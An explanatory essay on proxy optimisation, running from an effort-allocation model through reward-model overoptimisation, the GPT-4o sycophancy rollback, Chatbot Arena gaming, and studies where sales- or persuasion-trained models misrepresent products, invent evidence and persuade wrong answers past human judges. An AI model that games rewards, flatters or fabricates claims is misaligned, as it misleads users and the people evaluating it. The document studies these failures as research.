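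A small example shows how large the effect can be. A producer has 40 hours to divide between polish (*x* hours), which buyers notice at once, and soundness (*y* hours), which they mostly don't. Suppose that

- revenue = 10√*x* + 2√*y*
- value to buyers = 2√*x* + 10√*y*.

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task achieves less than the one before. If the producer divides her time evenly, revenue and value are both 12√20, or about 53.7.

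To earn the most, she should move hours to polish until an extra hour on either task would bring in the same revenue. That happens when 10/(2√*x*) = 2/(2√*y*), or *x* = 25*y*. She therefore spends 40/26, or about 1.5 hours, on soundness and the other 38.5 on polish.

| Hours on soundness | Revenue | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 61.1 | 42.6 |
| 5 | 63.6 | 34.2 |
| 1.5 | 64.5 | 24.8 |

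Compared with the even split, revenue rises by 20% and value falls by 54%. Most of the extra revenue comes from the first ten hours she moves. The final step, from 5 hours to 1.5, raises revenue by 0.9 and lowers value by 9.4. A producer who wanted more revenue but stopped short of the maximum would do much less harm.

In this example, working longer could not make up for always choosing the revenue-maximising split, even though the usual argument for paying by results is that people work harder. Someone who always chose that split would need 187 hours to provide as much value as she did in 40 hours with an even split, and a week has only 168 hours.

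Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when part of the work is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to incentives. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same person's attention. They thought this explained why a newspaper might pay freelance writers by the word but its staff reporters a salary, and why the owner of a franchised shop has strong financial incentives while the manager of an identical company-owned shop may have none. These patterns fit the theory, but they could have other causes.

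A fixed wage has a drawback too, because the producer no longer gains anything by working hard. Employers can sometimes avoid the choice by giving the easily measured work to one person who is paid by results and the rest to someone on a salary. They can also let a worker own what he might otherwise neglect. A driver who owns his van has a reason to maintain it even if he is paid by the delivery.

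Customers have fewer options than employers, because they cannot put an independent seller on a salary. The seller depends on revenue, so she always has a strong incentive to favour what buyers can see. But customers can get better information. If an inspector's reports made buyers care more about soundness, so that revenue became 10√*x* + 5√*y*, the producer would spend 8 hours on soundness instead of 1.5. Value would rise from 24.8 to 39.6, even if she cared about money as much as before. The restaurant hygiene cards in Los Angeles worked in much the same way.

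### Overoptimisation in AI training

AI developers ran into the same problem when they began training language models on human preferences. Asking people to judge every answer is expensive, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, but the reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want.

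Gao and colleagues measured what happens when language models are optimised too far against a proxy for human judgement. They needed a huge number of judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

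They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The gold score *R*, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

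- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly it backfires later. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
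| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Normal noise never makes the true score fall, so it could not have produced these curves. Gao and colleagues thought the decline was mostly extremal. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, but the researchers found no simple formula for how much.

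These experiments used models that are now very old, and a reward model in place of people, but the general pattern has held up in later work. Some newer training methods learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not mean much.

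Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Once *K* reaches about log *M*, further optimisation brings no more gain and may do harm. Adding data also has diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold model.

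That theory assumes true rewards are normally distributed. Developers often limit KL divergence to stop a model from drifting too far, but Kwa and colleagues argued that this may fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model answers as before, except that once in 100,000 times it produces something that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million. Its average reward rises by 10 although its behaviour has hardly changed, and users gain nothing. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so this was probably not happening in practice, but they warned that future sources of reward might be different. If revenue were used as a reward, its errors could be heavy-tailed.

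### Is the fault in the measure or in the maximising?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it *value capture* when simplified metrics replace people's richer values. A novelist who wants to write well might start checking her daily sales, and after a few years she may want the sales instead. According to Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, Nguyen thinks value capture is a problem because the metric distorts the values people care about.

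Neth agrees that aiming at a proxy can go wrong, but he doesn't think distortion alone explains why. Every proxy leaves something out, and people often use one because the real goal is too complicated to measure. He therefore asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

In a model published by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in 2020, the world has several good features, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy covers only some of them. Maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could raise the proxy instead. The producer in the effort example kept 1.5 hours for soundness only because buyers noticed it a little. If they didn't notice it at all, she would spend no time on it, and value would fall to 12.6.

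Maximising only part of a goal can be better or worse than doing nothing, depending on the starting point. In Neth's example, the true goal is the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, a total of 4.25. This is a loss if she started with 3 of each (a total of 6) and a small gain if she started with 2 of each (a total of 4), although she could have had 3.32 of each.

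Neth calls his main condition Actual Balance. It holds when the proxy leaves out something that currently exists above its minimum, and losing that thing would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone. Neth thinks the condition often holds, because the present world usually reflects some balance between the things people care about. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers published may do better research for a while, but if its papers end up with no significance, publishing more of them won't make up for that.

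The proof shows where maximising a proxy ends up, but not how soon things start to get worse. Neth accepts that a proxy may be useful for a long time, and that using one may be fine if people don't optimise too hard. He suggests stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. But he admits that people need some way to notice the decline, and the harm may take a long time to appear.

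Neth's model assumes that what people truly value stays the same while they pursue the proxy, so they can in principle compare the two and stop. But if their values change, as Nguyen worries, they may not want to stop. The novelist whose values have changed may see her rising sales and conclude that everything is going well. Neth's argument is the better guide to when a company should stop pursuing a target, but it doesn't cover cases where the people in charge have forgotten why they chose it.

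### Observing revenue and targeting it

Suppose three producers like the one in the effort example work 20, 40 and 60 hours, and each divides the time evenly out of habit. Their revenues are 37.9, 53.7 and 65.7, and the value of each producer's work equals the revenue. Anyone who compared them would conclude that revenue is a perfect measure of value.

Then the 40-hour producer alone starts aiming at revenue. Her revenue rises to 64.5, almost level with the 60-hour producer's, while the value of her work falls to 24.8, the lowest of the three. If the other two do the same, revenue will rank all three correctly again, but each unit of revenue will correspond to only 0.38 units of value instead of 1. An observer who relied on the old relationship would overestimate the value of everyone's work.

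Sellers nearly always want revenue, so nobody can observe it in a market where it isn't already a target. The modest correlations between price and tested quality come from markets where firms were trying to make money, so they already include the effects of ordinary commercial pressure. They are a reasonable guide while that pressure stays about the same, but a much worse guide to what will happen when a company ties everyone's bonus to sales, tests thousands of versions of a web page or trains an AI system to sell.

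People who observe a measure can also add to the pressure to aim at it. A newspaper that prints a weekly bestseller list gives publishers a reason to aim at the list, and an investor known to fund the fastest-growing start-ups will soon meet founders who have pursued fast growth to get funding. A researcher who looks through old sales records doesn't have this effect, because the sales have already happened.

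## What happens when AI systems are trained to win approval or sales?

Developers routinely train AI systems to write answers that people prefer, and they can use much the same methods to train a system to sell. This training selects for sales far more strongly than ordinary commerce does. A shop might try a handful of sales pitches in a year, but a developer can have a model write thousands in a day and adjust it towards the most successful ones.

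### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. *Preference training* comes next, and its best-known version is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers sometimes have another AI model make the comparisons because that is cheaper than using people.

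The reward model usually turns its scores into predictions with a simple formula. The chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. If the gap is 3 points, it predicts 95%.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that what developers want, what raters approve and what the reward model predicts can all differ. A language model may exploit the reward model's mistakes, as in the overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues. People can often spot this by reading a few answers. The language model may also exploit the raters' mistakes, for instance by arguing confidently for a wrong answer. This is harder to catch because the developers may make the same mistakes when they check the results.

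### How does this compare with a market?

Preference training resembles a market in that raters choose between competing answers, and the kind they choose becomes more common. It avoids one fault of markets, because a poor rater's choice counts as much as a rich one's. Developers can also select their raters in ways that sellers can't select their customers. For example, they could hire doctors to compare medical answers, give them an hour for each pair and pay them extra for accuracy.

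People who rate AI answers for training usually lose nothing by choosing badly, and they choose before anyone has used the answer. Preference training therefore treats every answer as a search good, which buyers can judge by inspection. But many answers are experience goods, which can be judged only after use, or credence goods, which are hard to judge even then. A recipe may read well and turn out badly when cooked. A disappointed cook can buy a different cookbook next time, but the rater who preferred the recipe may never try it, and the vote stays in the training data.

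Companies can make up for some of this by collecting feedback from real users, who may come back after trying the advice. OpenAI did so in 2025, with poor results.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

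OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights can be enough to reverse which answer wins. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the user signal gives them 5 and 9:

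| Weight on main signal | Weight on user signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test that specifically measured sycophancy. It released the update based on the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add such tests, and to block future releases because of experts' doubts even when the user data looked good.

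This is the company's own early account, and the update combined several changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. The user trial failed either way. OpenAI asked users whether they liked the model, and their approval counted in favour of a version that it withdrew within days.

Experiments suggest that those users were not unusual. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, people rated the flattering answers higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, although it left them less inclined to be considerate towards others.

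The participants' willingness to return is a problem for anyone who uses repeat purchases to judge quality. A diner who gets bad food has a reason to stay away, but someone who is wrongly told that he was right in a quarrel with his sister may come back for more advice. The participants only said what they intended to do, and some might tire of the flattery after a few months. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to capture such later reactions by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually find out that the advice was bad, but a man who never learns what his sister thought may remain satisfied for years.

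### Can training teach a model to defend wrong answers?

In 2024 Wen and colleagues reported that preference training could make people worse at recognising mistakes. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, with three minutes for each question about a story and ten for each program. They earned more for judging correctly.

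Training made people approve more answers, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. People accepted many more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
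| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of.

The study became a standard example of the danger, but later work has considerably weakened its evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training process had cut the stories to a fraction of their length. They estimate that in about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from the remaining text. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to be correct, and could raise its score mainly by making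 plausible arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general chatbot preferences. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems fragile even when the stories are cut.

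They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, which had also received many truncated problems. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary preference training does, but may be a better guide to what happens when neither the model nor the judge has enough information to find the right answer.

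### What does a high rank on a chatbot leaderboard mean?

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the same kind of formula as a reward model. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

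A high rank on Chatbot Arena helps a company attract customers and press coverage, so companies have a reason to aim for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had been privately testing many versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The company behind the site, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but an AI company that can choose among noisy scores will tend to choose one that is too high by chance. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they were 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about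 22 points too high on average.

Arena also said that any company could test private versions if the site had room, and that it published a score only for the model a company actually released. The programmer Simon Willison thought this missed the point. If the published score came entirely from votes cast after the company chose which version to release, lucky results in private testing would not inflate it. But private testing also shows a company which of several different versions voters like best, and that advantage would last. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in their own tests, and the scores were 1,097 and 1,059. Their simulations suggested that testing 10 or 20 versions might gain a company 50 to 100 points, though the paper's figures for this are inconsistent.

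Companies can also train on the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it on questions similar to the site's. As the share rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. Most of the researchers worked for or with Cohere, a smaller competitor, and they say the site's treatment of their model prompted the study.

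According to The Decoder, the site's operators said it was good if testing helped companies suit millions of people's preferences. Whether that is good depends on which qualities people reward. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick model ranked second on the site, and people who tried the model wondered why. Meta had tuned the leaderboard version for conversation, and it differed slightly from the version Meta had released.

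*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, not how well a model performs on long, consequential tasks. This probably goes too far, because a model that can't write working code should lose many contests about code. Singh and colleagues themselves call ability an important factor in the rankings. A gap of several hundred points is good evidence that one model is better than another, but a gap of 20 may reflect luck, private testing or a friendlier tone. LMArena has since become more open about its methods. According to its *Leaderboard Policy*, it has publicly logged every change to them since September 2025.

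### Training a model to sell

Purchases might be a better training target than approval, since raters spend no money when they approve of something. El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win customers, votes or "likes" in *Moloch's Bargain*. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters.

For the sales task, the model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote two sales pitches, with instructions to stay true to the description. A third model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 customers with different personalities, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer compared the pitches and had to buy one of the two products. The other tasks worked the same way, with campaign speeches based on politicians' biographies and social media posts based on news articles.

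El and Zou compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the pitch most customers chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what the customers thought about both pitches. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

The paper's summary says that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods:

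| Model and method | Contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The "6.3% increase in sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, when an even match would give 50%. The 14.0% rise in flagged pitches is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 of the 1,024 products in the test. El and Zou ran the check three times and averaged the results. In two of the runs, the checker flagged the same share of pitches before and after training, so the whole increase came from the third.

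Qwen's results also fit badly with the idea that misrepresentation won customers. Its misrepresentation rose by more than half under rejection fine-tuning, but its sales barely increased.

The summary's election figures mix the two models. Llama gained 4.9% in votes, while Qwen had the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populist language, under a method that gained it only 2.4 points. The social media figures both describe Qwen after text feedback, when it won 57.5% of its contests and the share of its posts flagged for disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama also became more popular under the same training, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

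Some of the checks were also crude. The disinformation check tested only whether a text contained numbers missing from the source. It would catch one model's post about a bombing in Pakistan, which changed "at least 78" deaths to 80, but would miss a false claim without a number. The populism check searched for phrases such as "fight for the people", which an honest candidate might use.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by details such as age, sex and income. This gave better evidence that training to sell can increase misrepresentation. Under text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and it was higher after training in all three runs. Populist language increased again. On average, though, disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

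They also tested the pitches on real people. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), very close to its result with the simulated customers. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported odds of about 1 in 6,000 suggest.

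The human check shows that a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real ones. It does not show that people preferred the misleading pitches, and nobody in it spent money or received a product. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so a model could win a sale with an invented detail and not risk losing one. For example, one trained model claimed without any basis that a watch case was silicone. Real customers might have returned the case if it turned out to be something else. El and Zou mention that feedback from real people could reduce the problem for this reason.

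### Can a model learn to persuade honestly?

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where it is easier to tell whether a claim is made up. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. After each turn, the juror stated the probability that it would convict. The reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

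The prosecutors became much more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. It also went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. Both models used over 25% more kinds of improper tactic, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressing the juror to change its mind. They also invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, although they had not trained on either task.

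The tactics most closely associated with a convinced juror included misrepresentation and false information, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could favour whichever was easiest to learn.

When the researchers asked the models whether their invented claims were true, the models sometimes answered yes, so they were not always lying in the ordinary sense. They also became worse at recognising inventions as training went on. Wei and colleagues tried to correct this by also training the models to spot false claims. The models became almost perfect at this but used about as many improper tactics as before.

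Telling the models which tactics were acceptable helped at first, as did training them on examples of honest persuasion. Both effects faded when the reward still depended only on the juror. Some models used a tactic even after writing in their reasoning that it was forbidden.

Changing the reward worked much better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 points for each kind of improper tactic that a checking model found. Suppose one prosecutor raises the juror's probability from 10% to 90% using three kinds of improper tactic, while another raises it to 50% honestly. Without the penalty, they score 0.8 and 0.4, so training favours the first. The penalty lowers the first prosecutor's score to −0.1, so training favours the second.

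The best results came from combining this penalty with the guidance and with honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini:

| Change during training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, rewarded only for convincing the juror | +76% | +132% |
| Persuasion, with guidance, examples and penalty | +31% | +48.5% |
| Improper tactics, rewarded only for convincing the juror | over +25% | over +25% |
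| Improper tactics, with guidance, examples and penalty | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The combined method made the model both more persuasive and more honest, though less persuasive than rewarding sales alone would have. A company that trained its sales agent this way could therefore lose customers to a rival that rewarded only sales, unless customers or regulators punished the rival's false claims.

The improvement in honesty may also be smaller than it looks. The model that gave out the penalties also counted the improper tactics afterwards, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to use tactics that it missed. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. The checker also had a complete list of the evidence in each trial, which made invented witnesses fairly easy to spot. A company selling financial advice or medical software would rarely have such a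 list, and would need to pay someone to establish the facts before it could penalise a model for getting them wrong.

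## Do sales and usage show that AI-produced work is good?

Unlike El and Zou's simulated shoppers, the people and companies that pay for AI systems can return a product or cancel a subscription, and the industry's revenue has still grown quickly. Many of these buyers use the systems daily and could easily switch to a rival. For them at least, AI tools meet several of the conditions under which lasting revenue is good evidence that a seller solves its buyers' problems.

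Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither figure comes from audited accounts. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, which is what a company would earn in a year if customers kept buying as much as they did that month.

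Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year in the United States. Such estimates are usually based on how much people would want to be paid to give up a service, as in the TikTok study, so they include any mistakes people make about what the service does for them.

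### Revenue as a marker of progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses revenue to help predict when AI will be able to take over programming. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its three methods works as follows:

1. Measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.
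2. Compare the index with the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points.
3. Guess how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder.
4. Work out when the index, now rising by about 15 points a year, will reach the matching score.

The pattern can't continue for long. A company with revenue of $60 billion would reach $600 billion after another 15 points and $6 trillion after 15 more, about a fifth of the output of the American economy. The forecasters expect growth to slow, and put the current rate at fivefold to sevenfold a year even though Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold. They also note that revenue depends on things other than ability, such as how much computing power a company uses to serve customers and its profit on each sale.

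They give more weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers, partly because they find it easier to estimate the speed-up an Automated Coder would bring than the revenue it would bring. The third method uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging, though they admit they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

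An earlier post, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), suggested a simpler marker: whether revenue from coding AI would soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers. This marker could miss the milestone, because if several companies could build an Automated Coder, competition might push its price far below an engineer's salary, as it did with Product A. Revenue would then stay low even though the work was excellent.

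The forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* makes the more basic objection that a chart of AI revenue is uninformative without an account of what will keep revenue rising. Anyone who extended a few years of Tesla's fastest growth would likewise conclude that the company will one day take over the world economy. We reject that conclusion because we understand what would stop it. The AI Futures Project partly answers the objection by relating revenue to AI ability instead of to time. But any two things that have both grown rapidly for a few years will look closely related, whatever the reason.

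Revenue might also be a good measure of a model's ability but a poor guide to the quality of individual pieces of work. If a better model led customers to order twice as many reports, its developer's revenue could double while the share of bad reports stayed the same.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used profit to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems capable of earning its early investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. This may have been a sensible way to settle when Microsoft's rights to the technology would end, since profit is easier to verify than general intelligence. But it is a poor measure of ability, because a company can earn that much without AGI. Apple made more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, mostly by selling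 phones. When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025, they said that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim to have reached AGI.

### How do AI systems do on paid work?

Several tests give AI systems work that people have been paid to do. The results depend heavily on who judges the work.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, published in February 2025, uses about 1,500 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid $1 million in total. In about half of the jobs, a model has to write code that passes tests prepared by professional engineers. In the rest, which account for most of the money, it has to choose the same proposal as the manager who originally ran the job.

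GDPval, also from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, including editors, social workers and estate agents. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and pick the one they prefer.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set a harder standard in *Remote Labor Index*. The test has 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it.

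| Test | What counts as success | Best result at launch | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (coding jobs) | Code passes the engineers' tests | 26% | about 80% (November 2025, revised set of jobs) |
| GDPval | Expert rates it as good as a professional's work, or better | 48% | about 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluator thinks a client would accept it | 2.5% | 15.8% |

Progress has been fast on all three tests. But they differ in their tasks as well as their judges, so the gap between 80% and 15.8% does not measure how much stricter clients are than automatic tests.

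Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. They warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. For example, a freelancer often has to find out what the client wants, but in these tests that information is already in the written brief.

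The best pass rate on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a newer test of professional tasks with checkable results, is 45.9%. The same model scored 77.4%, which suggests that much of its work was partly right. Whether such work is worth anything to a customer depends on how easily somebody can find and fix the parts that are wrong.

Some results show only how models compare with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866 points, on a scale where another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has 1,600. By the usual formula for such ratings, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. A customer can't tell from this whether either model would prepare a tax return correctly.

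Two of the tests also report how many dollars a model "earned", meaning what clients had paid people for the jobs it completed. This usefully gives more weight to bigger jobs, but it does not forecast revenue, because the price of a logo would fall if any AI system could design one. It also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The Remote Labor Index allowed Fable 5, the model that scored 15.8%, up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable piece of work would cost about $950, and the client would still have to find out which one in roughly six was acceptable.

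### When the judge cannot open the files

That last step is difficult, as an experiment in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows. The researchers built an AI judge to replace their human evaluators. They adjusted its threshold until it agreed with people about how often earlier models succeeded, and then gave it work from two newer ones:

| Model | Acceptable according to people | Acceptable according to the AI judge |
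|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but it greatly overestimated how good the new ones were. The researchers think it failed because checking this kind of work means inspecting the files in professional software, which AI systems still use badly. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model, but it also supplied a picture from an image generator that would have impressed anyone who looked only at that.

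Many customers are in the same position as the AI judge. A shop owner who commissions a website may never look at the code. If newer models improve the appearance of their work faster than its substance, her satisfaction will rise faster than the quality does.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Work that passes a test may still be unusable. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged that none of it was ready to add to the projects. Even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, for instance to add missing tests and documentation.

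In a larger study in 2026, METR asked maintainers of such projects to review AI-written solutions that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half. This overstates the failure rate in normal use, because human programmers can usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and the AI systems could not. The maintainers also rejected some of the human-written solutions that the projects had originally accepted. Both studies used models that are now old, so the rates may have changed considerably, but automatic tests still miss much of what maintainers look for.

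Users can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. Quartz (2026) describes an earlier METR trial in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. METR later found signs of a speed-up with newer tools, though it considered the evidence unreliable. Because the developers in the earlier trial believed AI was saving them time, they would have been willing to pay well for a subscription even though it slowed them down.

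### From more code to more software

In principle, companies can compare what they spend on AI with what they get for it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools made 180% more *commits* (saved batches of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users install.

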